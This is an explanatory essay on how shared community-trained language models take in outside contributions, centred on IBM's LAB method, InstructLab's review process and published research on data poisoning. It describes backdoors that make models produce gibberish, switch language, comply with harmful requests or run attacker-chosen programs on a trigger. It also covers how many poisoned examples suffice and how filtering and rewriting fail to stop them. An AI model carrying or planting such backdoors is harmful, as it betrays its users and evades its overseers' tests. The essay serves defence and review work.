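# Reviewing, tracing and rejecting community contributions to a shared AI model

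## How outside contributions become part of a shared model

A community-built language model is a model that one project trains and releases and that outsiders help improve. Outsiders mostly submit short pieces of text, either a few example questions with good answers or a document on some subject with questions about it. The project's maintainers decide which submissions enter the training data. The project then retrains the model and releases it to everyone. This arrangement comes from open-source software, where strangers have improved shared programs for decades. Submissions to either kind of project can be wrong, unlawful or hostile, but models present an added difficulty because nobody can read a trained model the way a programmer reads code.

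### Foundation models and their many copies

A foundation model is a large neural network, trained on general text at great expense, that many people then adapt to their own purposes. It consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the network's output resembles the examples it receives. In the first phase, pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the next word or word-fragment across trillions of them. This takes thousands of processors months, according to *LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024), an IBM paper that also describes the training method central to this subject.

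Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller collection of examples. It also gives the model much of its safety behaviour, meaning its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output, as measured by stated tests. In instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning most relevant here, each example pairs a request, such as to summarise a news article in two lines, with a response worth imitating. Meta's Llama 2 needed only tens of thousands of human-written pairs for this. Hardly any volunteers can pay for pretraining, but instruction tuning is small enough in scale that anyone who knows a subject can help by writing a few good answers about it.

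At present most such improvements end up in separate copies. Anyone may download an open model and fine-tune it, which creates another model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. In that data, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives across five generations. That figure overstates the number of improvements, since 13 of Granite's 18 direct derivatives were quantizations, which store the same parameters at lower precision to save memory. An improvement in one branch of such a family does not reach the others unless somebody transfers it. The pattern has continued. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69% of the new derivatives it tracked in February 2026 built on one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

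The AI Alliance's *InstructLab* page, which promotes a project for pooling contributions, lists three problems with making separate copies of a model. Users have to pick whichever copy fits them best and cannot easily extend it. People with ideas must first learn to copy and retrain a model. No community reviews the copies or sets standards for them. The page is partly a sales pitch, though the family trees on Hugging Face support the first complaint. Separate copies are useful when people want different things from a model. The case for a shared model is strongest for improvements that nearly every user would want.

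### Raffel's proposal

In December 2021, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel argued for a common model in *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*. He observed that developers release a pretrained model once and then leave it frozen until a better one replaces it. If the programming language Python had stayed frozen after its first release, it would lack many of its basic features and thousands of corrections, most of which came from its community of developers.

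Software projects manage outside contributions through version control, which records every change. A contributor opens a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files that others can inspect. Automated tests run on the change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. People who cannot agree may fork the project, meaning they copy it and develop the copy on their own.

Raffel described what a model would need to work the same way. Ordinary training alters every parameter at every step, so contributors would have to send the entire model even for a minor change. Raffel and co-workers had found that updating as few as 0.5% of the parameters could give similar performance, which suggested that contributors could send small patches instead. Raffel illustrated the rest of the scheme with an invented project called CLAMP. Two institutions train the model further in parallel, and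 its maintainers combine their updates into version 1.0.1. Another group contributes a test of how well the model handles English by non-native speakers. A later proposal to shrink the model fails that test, so the maintainers reject it. When a group wants the model to process source code, the maintainers judge this out of scope, and the group forks CLAMP.

Testing is the weak point of the analogy, as Raffel partly concedes. Developers judge a pretrained model on dozens of tasks, and each may require hundreds or thousands of training steps before they can measure the result, so checking every contribution this way could require too much computation. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, Raffel's 2023 version in *Communications of the ACM*, adds the software researcher Christian Kästner's deeper point that people can ask whether a model is acceptable but seldom have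 a specification for judging whether it is correct. Raffel's remarks on vetting also cover only performance and bias, and omit malicious contributors.

Some of the tools soon followed. *Git-Theta* (2023) introduced a version-control system for models that stores small updates and combines those of different contributors.

### Two meanings of "merging"

Software developers talk about "merging" a pull request, and machine-learning researchers talk about "merging" models. These are different operations, and a project that takes outside contributions may perform both, so they need separate names.

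Here, accepting a contribution means adding it to the project's training data. The shared model doesn't change until the next retraining round, when the project updates it once on the contributions accepted so far.

Weight merging means combining the parameters of separately trained models into one model. This is the sense Raffel had in mind. In the simplest form one averages two models number by number:

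θ_avg = ½(θ₁ + θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters. Plain averaging usually fails unless both models descend from the same starting model, for reasons that Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain. The order of the units inside a network's layers is arbitrary. Two networks with separate origins may therefore hold the same feature in different places, and averaging them mixes features that have nothing to do with each other. Models fine-tuned from one parent keep the parent's order. They also stay close to it, which matters because of a bound on the damage:

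loss(θ_avg) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The loss is the model's error on some set of examples, L is a limit on how sharply that error can curve as the parameters change, and the last term is the squared distance between the models. Fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, so the distance is small and the average cannot be much worse than its two sources. The guarantee covers only the examples used to measure the loss. If those contain no harmful requests, it doesn't cover refusals.

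Contributed data is text that a maintainer can read before accepting it, but contributed weights are a very long list of numbers, which the maintainer can judge only by running tests on the model.

### The LAB method, step by step

LAB, short for Large-scale Alignment for chatBots, is the clearest and best-documented example of a method for turning small text contributions into a trained model. IBM and Red Hat built InstructLab on it, and Red Hat said the aim was to regularly build one model from community submissions. IBM donated the computers for the retraining, according to Red Hat's *What is InstructLab?*. The project no longer runs in that form. In September 2025 InstructLab announced that it would split into separate toolkits, and its repository for contributions is now a read-only archive.

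The process begins with a taxonomy, a tree that divides everything the model should learn into smaller and smaller tasks. Its knowledge branch contains documents such as textbooks and manuals, arranged by field. The foundational skills branch covers mathematics, coding, language and reasoning, and Sudalairaj and colleagues filled it from existing public datasets. The third branch, compositional skills, covers tasks that combine knowledge and foundational skills. For example, writing a company-wide email about last quarter's results requires some finance, some arithmetic and the ability to write formal prose.

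Each branch ends in a leaf, which holds seed examples, the hand-written questions and answers from which a model generates many more training examples. The LAB paper attached one to three seed examples to each leaf. InstructLab later asked for at least five, but a complete skill contribution could still be just a few lines of text, according to the copy of its instructions at Ecosyste.ms.

The next step is synthetic data generation, in which a teacher model writes training examples for another model. LAB's teacher was Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. It produced the training examples for skills in four stages.

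1. The teacher reads the seed examples of a single leaf and writes new questions in the same style. Keeping to one leaf at a time is deliberate. Earlier methods drew seed examples at random from the whole pool, and their teachers tended to drift towards a few favourite kinds of question and neglect unusual tasks.
2. The teacher filters its own questions and discards those that are off-topic, potentially harmful or beyond what a language model can answer.
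3. It writes answers, with one set of instructions for precise subjects and another for creative ones.
4. It scores each question and answer from 1 to 3. A score of 1 means the answer is wrong, irrelevant, unsafe or incomplete, 2 means correct but terse, and 3 means correct, thorough and well written. Incorrect and irrelevant pairs drop out, as do pairs that break the stated principles.

The process for knowledge is similar, except that the teacher also receives the contributed document and must base its answers on it. The teacher then checks that each answer is faithful to the document. This guards against claims the teacher made up, but not against errors in the document, because a false statement copied accurately would pass.

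Training then runs in two phases, knowledge tuning and skill tuning, with replay between them. Replay mixes earlier training examples into later training, because a network otherwise tends to overwrite what it has learned.

| Phase | New material | Samples | Replayed material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tuning, step 1 | Knowledge with short answers | 630,000 | None |
| Knowledge tuning, step 2 | Knowledge with long answers; foundational skills | 230,000 | Data from step 1 |
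| Skill tuning | Compositional skills | 550,000 | Data from both knowledge steps |

Sudalairaj and colleagues report 1.2 million synthetic samples, 617,000 for knowledge and 588,000 for skills. They do not give the number of leaves, so the expansion per contribution can only be estimated. If the skills branches had 1,000 leaves, each leaf would have yielded 588 samples on average from at most three seed examples. The average would fall below 100 only if there were more than 5,880 leaves. On any plausible count, a few lines of text turn into hundreds of training examples. As a result, Red Hat (2024) warned contributors, the model's answers will be about as good as the examples they supply. A maintainer who reads five seed examples has therefore read only a tiny part of what the model will train on.

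The method worked on the tests its developers chose. Merlinite-7B, one of two models they trained, scored 7.66 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, against 7.34 for the best comparable model. The other, Labradorite-13B, narrowly won, 7.23 to 7.20. However, all the reported tests measure ability, not refusals. The data also came from a tree the researchers had curated themselves, so the results do not show how well LAB works when careless or hostile strangers contribute.

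### Four kinds of bad contribution

A maintainer has to keep out four kinds of contribution: malicious, mistaken, unlicensed or private, and harmless to read but harmful to train on. Reviewers need different knowledge to judge each kind.

Malicious contributions are attempts at data poisoning, which means adding material to training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a file of ordinary customer-service answers might train the model to praise one company's product whenever a certain phrase occurs in the question. This is a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Routine tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. A large dataset may offer little protection. *Follow the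 Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Souly and others in which the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew.

Contributors can introduce errors without meaning harm, as has happened on Wikipedia. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit organisation, pays contributors to translate articles and automates most of the work with language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reported that editors found some of the translations had introduced errors, including a draft about the La Bourdonnayes, a French noble family. A reader can correct a Wikipedia article in a minute, but in a system like LAB the same article would serve as the source of truth for a whole batch of synthetic answers.

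A contributor may also have no right to share a contribution, even if it is accurate and well written. A hospital's discharge letters, for example, would make excellent medical examples but would reveal private information about patients. Copyright is often harder to judge. LAB accepted only documents with permissive licences, but Sudalairaj and colleagues point out that the terms of commercial models typically forbid using their output to improve other models. Seed examples that a volunteer drafted with such a model may look the same as hand-written ones. Maintainers also can't rely on the licence label attached to a file. Laufer and colleagues found that the licences of derivative models on Hugging Face drifted from restrictive towards permissive, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. A provenance record would help by documenting who made a piece of data, its source, its licence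 and what was done to it.

The last kind contains no objectionable text. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which complied with none of their 520 harmful requests. They removed anything openly harmful from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, then selected the 100 remaining examples that most resembled known harmful ones in the model's internal representation. Fine-tuning on those 100 raised compliance with the harmful requests to 71%, compared with 66% for 100 openly harmful examples and 13% for 100 random Alpaca examples. The selected examples were mostly lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

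The 71% is a worst case because the researchers deliberately searched for it, and an honest contributor is unlikely to submit such a set by chance. The 13% is more relevant to everyday review because it shows that ordinary data, picked without any design, had already weakened this model's refusals, though the figure varied a good deal between runs.

Newer and much larger datasets show the same effect. Reddy and colleagues studied Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. For each example, they computed the gradient, which is the direction in which training on it would push a model's parameters. They then removed the fifth of the collection whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe responses. Attacks using text optimised to break down refusals succeeded 47.7% of the time on a small Qwen model trained on all of Tulu 3 and 37% of the time on one trained on the reduced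 set. When a language model instead chose which fifth to remove by reading the examples and grading their safety, the rate was 47.3%. Results were similar for small Llama and Olmo models.

The examples that the gradient method removed included more failed code runs and more arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and do not claim that they cause the damage, so a maintainer cannot yet turn them into a rule for reviewers. For this kind of contribution, the evidence has to come from the model, either from gradients or from testing a candidate build (a trial version trained with the new contributions) before release.

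## How much harmful data it takes, and whether it survives processing

A shared model trains on contributions from many people, so the harm one contributor can do depends on how much effect a few bad examples have among many good ones. If an attacker must supply a fixed share of the data, a project becomes safer as it grows because each contributor's share shrinks, but growth doesn't help if a fixed number of examples is enough. Most of the evidence concerns backdoors, which researchers can measure precisely by testing a model with and without the trigger.

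### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Attacks on instruction tuning go back at least to 2023, when Wan and co-workers attacked T5, an older Google model, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), as few as 100 poisoned examples made T5 treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. Researchers at that time often gave the amount of poison as a percentage. They did not vary the amount of clean data to test whether the percentage or the number of examples mattered.

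Souly and colleagues, a group drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran that test. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or word-fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, which made eight set-ups in all. For each set-up, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, placed at random positions in the data, for a total of 72 models.

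The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

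Two opposing effects may explain why the number stayed so steady. A larger model trains on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also learns more from each example.

The same pattern appeared with a second backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples, however many each update contains.

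Both of these backdoors are simple, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic pre-release fine-tuning.

### Backdoors planted in fine-tuning

A project like InstructLab fine-tunes an existing model, so the fine-tuning experiments in the same paper are closer to a maintainer's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had minimal effect on the attack success rate. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with the German backdoor. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

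For Llama, they fitted this formula to the results:

ASR ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples sits in an exponent of an exponent, so a few more of them can offset a great deal of clean data. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies the logarithm of n by five-thirds. An attacker can cancel that by making 0.86^β three-fifths as large, which takes between three and four extra examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one should not be stretched beyond the range they measured.

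There is also no universal safe number of poisoned examples. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a dataset of 1,000, it took 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) was at its highest setting, and 90 when it was a sixteenth of that. Maintainers can lower the learning rate, but the model would then presumably learn less from good contributions too.

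Ordinary testing would have missed these backdoors. One version of Llama, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that lacked it.

The trigger may also be something that occurs in normal use. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small models to classify security alerts as malicious or benign. About 100 of the 1,100 training examples were malicious alerts from a user called Alice, mislabelled as benign. In the test, both models labelled every malicious alert from Alice as benign.

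This result is weaker than it sounds. Both poisoned models scored 82.7% on the general test set. Before fine-tuning, one of them had labelled all of Alice's alerts malicious and scored 17.3% on the general set. The two general scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. In that case, the poisoned models are useless as classifiers and have no bias specific to Alice.

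### Whether the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but the speed varies widely. In the Pythia experiments, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. The rate depended on how the poison had been distributed, but Souly and colleagues could not find a rule for this. Fine-tuning on clean data was much more effective. When Llama received all its poison at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

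Training directly against the planted behaviour, with a hundred examples of German questions answered in English, cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. A larger set brought it almost to zero in Pythia. A maintainer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't target the correction as precisely. A project that replays its accepted contributions in every retraining round would also keep training on the poison, so it could not count on the backdoor fading.

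In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a more harmful backdoor would survive realistic post-training, a question Souly and colleagues had left open. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program the attacker chose.

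They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. With an ordinary trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name, the attack success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end. The rate was lower in the smaller models, at 51.9% and 13.1%. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

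In one of their comparisons, poison written as ordinary prose, which stated the link between trigger and command as though it were a fact, worked far better than poison written as sample conversations. With the ordinary trigger, the success rates were 92.7% and 3.2%, respectively. This matters for projects that accept documents, because contributed knowledge also consists of ordinary prose that states facts.

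The amounts of poison were very large, though. Hu and colleagues give 2,500 documents as 0.0005% of the corpus, so 0.1% was about half a million. They tried smaller amounts only in single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger. The success rate was 20.0% with the full amount, 0.8% with a tenth of it (about 50,000 documents) and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The rate was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which gives some idea of the noise.

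So this behaviour barely appeared, even with 32 attempts and ten times as many poisoned documents as had reliably produced gibberish. I don't think this refutes Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues never held the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the clean data. But it does show that the figure of 250 documents applies to one easy backdoor. Harder behaviours, and those that must last through further training, can need far more.

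### Harm without a trigger

Some training data does damage without a trigger. In emergent misalignment, narrowly bad examples make a model behave badly in general. According to the summary of this work in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on insecure code can cause bad behavior far outside programming, and fine-tuning on facts about Hitler can lead a model to adopt a Hitler persona. A volunteer could submit insecure code without meaning any harm. But that code would be a small part of a shared project's training data, so a maintainer needs to know how small a share of bad data is enough to do damage.

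The best measurements of small shares of harmful data concern a milder problem, biased opinions. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poison, which consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring Citroën than to the same statement with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, 71.2% at 0.01% and 71.5% at 0.1%.

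Their results also allow a rough check on whether the amount of poisoned data or its share of the training data matters. Every model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a small model with a high share of poisoned data sometimes received nearly the same amount of it as a large model with a low share. The table pairs such runs and gives the rise in biased preferences, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

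| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, a tenth of that share |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65M: +9.5 | 709M: +11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150M: +16.0 | 1.3B: +11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65M: +18.6 | 709M: +17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150M: +20.1 | 1.3B: +18.7 |

The amount of poison predicts the effect fairly well, despite the tenfold difference in its share of the training data. The share alone predicts the effect poorly. At 0.001%, the rise was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The lower two rows are weaker evidence because the effect levels off at around 20 points. Still, the results lend some support to Souly and colleagues' finding, using a different kind of poison.

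Clean instruction tuning removed most of the bias. At the highest amount of poison, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points of bias, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. Larger models lost more of the planted behaviour in this experiment, but they retained more of it in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. The two groups planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

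A third result, from research on subliminal learning, suggests that the share of harmful data matters. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. For example, training on strings of numbers written by another model can make a model favour owls. In the original experiments, the effect almost vanished when the two models belonged to different families. Draganov and colleagues developed a variant, Phantom Transfer, that works across families. A teacher model told to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, wrote brief answers to everyday requests, and the researchers discarded any answer with a detectable reference to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour the target.

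When the researchers mixed in clean data, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. They point out that this contradicts the finding of Souly and colleagues, but they tested only one target and one student model.

One possible explanation for these differing results is that clean data counteracts poison only where both affect the same inputs. Clean text never contains a secret trigger and seldom compares Citroën with Renault, so adding more of it changes little. In Phantom Transfer, clean and poisoned answers respond to the same sorts of everyday request, so each clean answer can slightly weaken the poison's effect. None of these researchers tested this explanation, but it fits a finding in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) that when random corruption lowers a model's general quality, the loss grows roughly as a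 power of the share of corrupted data.

An existing Swiss open model could help settle the matter. *Apertus* (2025) describes harmless poisons that its developers deliberately placed in its pretraining data. Some assert false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact. Others teach the model to reply in German after a trigger, through 50 conversations that each appear twice, making 100 examples. If competition matters, the Pokémon poisons should be less effective than their number suggests, because correct information about the same Pokémon appears elsewhere in the data. The German poison faces no such competition, but 100 examples failed in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues. Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as their largest model did. The poisons are public, but no results appear to have been published as of December 2026.

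### What filtering and rewriting remove

In the cases described so far, the poisoned text reached the model exactly as the attacker wrote it. In practice, developers filter their data and increasingly use a language model to rewrite it. A LAB-style project trains mostly on text that a teacher model wrote.

Standard filters for web text discard a lot of pages, but they reject poisoned pages only slightly more often than others. Graf and colleagues simulated poisoned comments on web pages and ran the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Only 5.5% of the pages passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, so most of the rejected pages would have failed without the poison. An attacker on the open web can make up for these losses by posting on more pages, while one who submits a contribution to a project avoids them if a maintainer accepts it.

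Rewriting documents is more selective in what it removes. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase poisoned documents paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what poisoned content remained.

| Poison | Share of documents in which it remained |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| Unsafe answer to a harmful question | 70.0% |
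| Trigger attached to that harmful question | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% |

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but changes its form, so it disrupts backdoors that rely on an odd string of characters but has little effect on a false claim in good prose. The two middle rows come from the same documents, most of which kept the unsafe answer but lost the trigger. This turns a hidden backdoor into openly harmful text, which a reviewer or filter is more likely to notice. Graf and colleagues did not train a model on the rewritten documents, so these figures measure what remained in the text, not its effect.

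Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, looked at text that a model generates from scratch. They poisoned models, had them answer a broad set of ordinary questions, and counted how many answers contained the poison. They put the rate below 0.1%, though their detailed results include values up to 1.1%. The rate was low even though the attack itself often succeeded almost every time, because at most 0.24% of the questions in the datasets they examined touched on the poisoned subjects. A model with a bias about Donald Trump, for example, will show it when someone asks about Trump.

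They then designed an attack to get around this by hiding the poison inside otherwise ordinary answers, so that the model learns to repeat it in unrelated contexts. In 13 of 15 tests, more than half of the synthetic answers from models with backdoors contained the poison, up from at most 0.45% before. The new method often weakened the backdoor in the original model, and the poison spread less when it was blended smoothly into the surrounding text.

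The study's reassuring results apply only partly to LAB, because Liang and colleagues assumed a poisoned teacher and clean questions. In LAB, the poison would arrive in the seed examples or the document, and the teacher would then write questions about the poisoned subject. The low default rates would be relevant if a project used its own earlier model as the teacher and that model had already been trained on a bad contribution.

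Phantom Transfer is the hardest case for both filtering and rewriting. Draganov and colleagues asked the fine-tuned models to name their favourite leader, country and so on. With a random tenth of the data removed as a control, the models named the target 58% of the time, averaged over four targets and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The average fell to 51% when a judge model with a full description of the attack filtered the data, and to 36% when another model paraphrased every answer. Draganov and colleagues call these reductions marginal, which seems too pessimistic about paraphrasing, since it cut the rate from 78% to 24% in one case. But neither method came close to stopping the attack.

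In these tests, every training example came from the biased teacher. A contributor who supplies a few hundred examples out of half a million has far less influence, and the evidence that the share matters suggests that such a small amount of this poisoned data is fairly harmless. In a LAB-style project, however, the teacher has as much influence as in these tests, so the choice of teacher deserves at least as much suspicion as any single contribution.

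Reviewers may be unable, even in principle, to detect harmful data by reading it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues used optimisation to construct training text that teaches a model a behaviour found nowhere in the text.

### One skill among a thousand

As a rough estimate, if 1,000 skills contributed equally to LAB's 550,000 skill-tuning examples, each would account for 550. One accepted skill could then exceed the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study if at least 46% of its examples still carried the poison after the teacher's filters.

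The rewriting results suggest which poisons might do that. About 359 of the 550 examples would still contain a claim if it survived at the rate Graf and colleagues found for opinions, and about 37 would still contain a trigger at the rate they found for triggers. However, the fine-tuning experiments are the better comparison. In those, 50 to 90 examples were enough for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, equal to 9% to 16% of the skill's examples.

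This is an illustration, not an estimate of risk. The number of skills is an assumption, and documents and question-answer pairs are different units. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. If each question-answer pair had 200 tokens, the 550 pairs would total 110,000 tokens, about a quarter of the total in the 250 documents.

The teacher is the least certain part of the calculation. None of these studies put a poisoned contribution through LAB, so they don't show how faithfully a teacher would carry a trigger over from a few seed examples into hundreds of new ones. LAB's scoring step should remove many openly unsafe answers, but it would probably keep a correct, thorough and well-written answer that recommends one company's product, because its criteria don't penalize that.

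A project could cap the number of synthetic examples it generates from each contribution. A cap of 40, for instance, would keep one skill below the range that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it would also limit what the model learns from honest contributors, and an attacker could get around it by submitting several skills under different names.

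## What existing projects accept, and who can reject

A few lines of accepted text can become hundreds of training examples, so a project needs rules about what to accept and people with the authority to refuse the rest. InstructLab's detailed rules are still available in its archived repository, and reviewers from Red Hat and IBM made the final decisions. Other projects have left those decisions to fellow contributors, volunteers' ratings or whoever runs the training.

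### One skill's path through InstructLab

One skill in the archive teaches a model to list synonyms. The user yanpliu wrote its six seed examples, such as a request for two synonyms of "attend" on separate lines. The archived files don't show how reviewers handled this skill, but InstructLab's published guides describe the review process for all skills.

The guides advised contributors to try a few questions on the current model first, to confirm that it answered badly. Contributors then wrote at least five questions and answers, totalling no more than around 2,300 words, and added a file naming their sources. The pull request form asked for the original model's answer to a sample question and the answer from a copy that the contributor had fine-tuned. Contributors also signed off under the Developer's Certificate of Origin, the procedure that the Linux kernel project uses for code.

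A program then checked that the file's format matched a fixed template and that the file of sources existed and wasn't empty. It could not check the quality of the answers or the sources.

If the format was right, a second program scanned the text for personal information, hate, abuse, profanity and sexual content. It posted the result as a comment on the pull request. When it found a possible violation, it also linked to a report with confidence scores. The documentation mentions no automatic rejection, so a person had to act on the result.

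That person was a triager, a reviewer who sorts submissions and sends back those that need more work. InstructLab's *Triaging contributions* gave triagers some simple questions, such as whether the skill had five examples, whether it had passed the automatic checks and whether a language model had obviously written the answers. Other questions needed judgement, such as whether the examples could improve the model at all and whether the skill was in the right part of the taxonomy. The location mattered because the directory names became part of the instructions to the teacher model.

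Triagers could ask for changes or mark a skill as rejected, but they could not accept one. Both the skills they approved and those they rejected went to a second team, the approvers, who gave final approval. According to the project's June 2024 community instructions, the reviewing teams came from Red Hat and IBM. When a triager was unsure, the triage team discussed the skill in a public meeting that the contributor could attend.

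The next step was a trial run of synthetic data generation, to see whether the teacher model could produce more examples from the seeds. Skills that passed went into a retraining round before the decision, and those that failed received a separate label. InstructLab's guide to knowledge contributions lists the labels that tracked this process and the expected time for each step.

| Label on the pull request | Who acts | Action | Expected time |
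|---|---|---|---|
| triage-needed | Triager | Reviews it and asks for changes | Days |
| triage-requested-changes | Contributor | Makes the changes | Days |
| precheck-generate-ready | Triager | Runs the checks and trial generation | Days |
| community-build-ready | Project's computers | Retrain the model | Weeks |
| None | Triager | Checks the results; the project accepts or closes the pull request | Not stated |

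These times are longer than the project advertised. On the front page of the same repository, the project told contributors that their changes would reach a model within days and that it intended to retrain at least weekly.

The documents also differ on when contributions were accepted. In the table, acceptance comes after retraining, so poor results could still stop a contribution. According to the June 2024 instructions, the project updated its model, Merlinite, some time after accepting a pull request. By December 2024, InstructLab's *Community Model Build Process* told the person running a build to choose which pull requests to load and copy them onto the build machine, which fits the order in the table. A maintainer setting up a similar project should probably choose that order too, because it keeps contributions that produce poor results out of the accepted data.

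### Grounds for rejection

Most of the written reasons for rejecting a skill concern usefulness, not harm. Triagers were to reject a skill if they couldn't verify that the model lacked it, if the examples were repetitive or didn't match the stated task, or if the answers left out the reasoning. A logic puzzle that needs several steps, for example, should not have a one-word answer. Triagers also rejected facts submitted as skills, such as how to fix an uncommon error in an IBM storage product.

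The guide also told triagers to reject answers that a language model had obviously written. It offered no tool for detecting them, and triagers who didn't know the style were to use ChatGPT or Bard until they could recognise it. A separate set of template replies asked contributors to remove the names of commercial models from their submissions, because the project was non-proprietary. In some cases, removing the names would also have removed a clue to where the text came from.

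Triagers had to escalate every safety-related skill to the approvers, even when they had no doubts of their own. Under the skills guide, InstructLab did not accept any adversarial questions and answers or "guard rails", its term for skills intended to make the model behave safely. It expected its own engineers to write the guard rails, saying that community versions might conflict with underlying engineering decisions.

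I think this restriction was sensible, since a model that learns its refusals from dozens of volunteers with different views would probably refuse inconsistently. But the rule sorts skills by subject, which is a poor guide to how they affect safety behaviour. The synonyms skill consists almost entirely of short lists, a format common among the harmless-looking examples that weakened refusals in He, Xia and Henderson's experiments. There is no sign that the skill did any damage, but its subject would not have led a triager to treat it as a safety matter.

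### How the scope narrowed

InstructLab set out to do more than it could manage. In March 2024, less than a month after the repository was created, the approvers raised the minimum number of seed examples from three to five. The project then ruled out several popular kinds of contribution.

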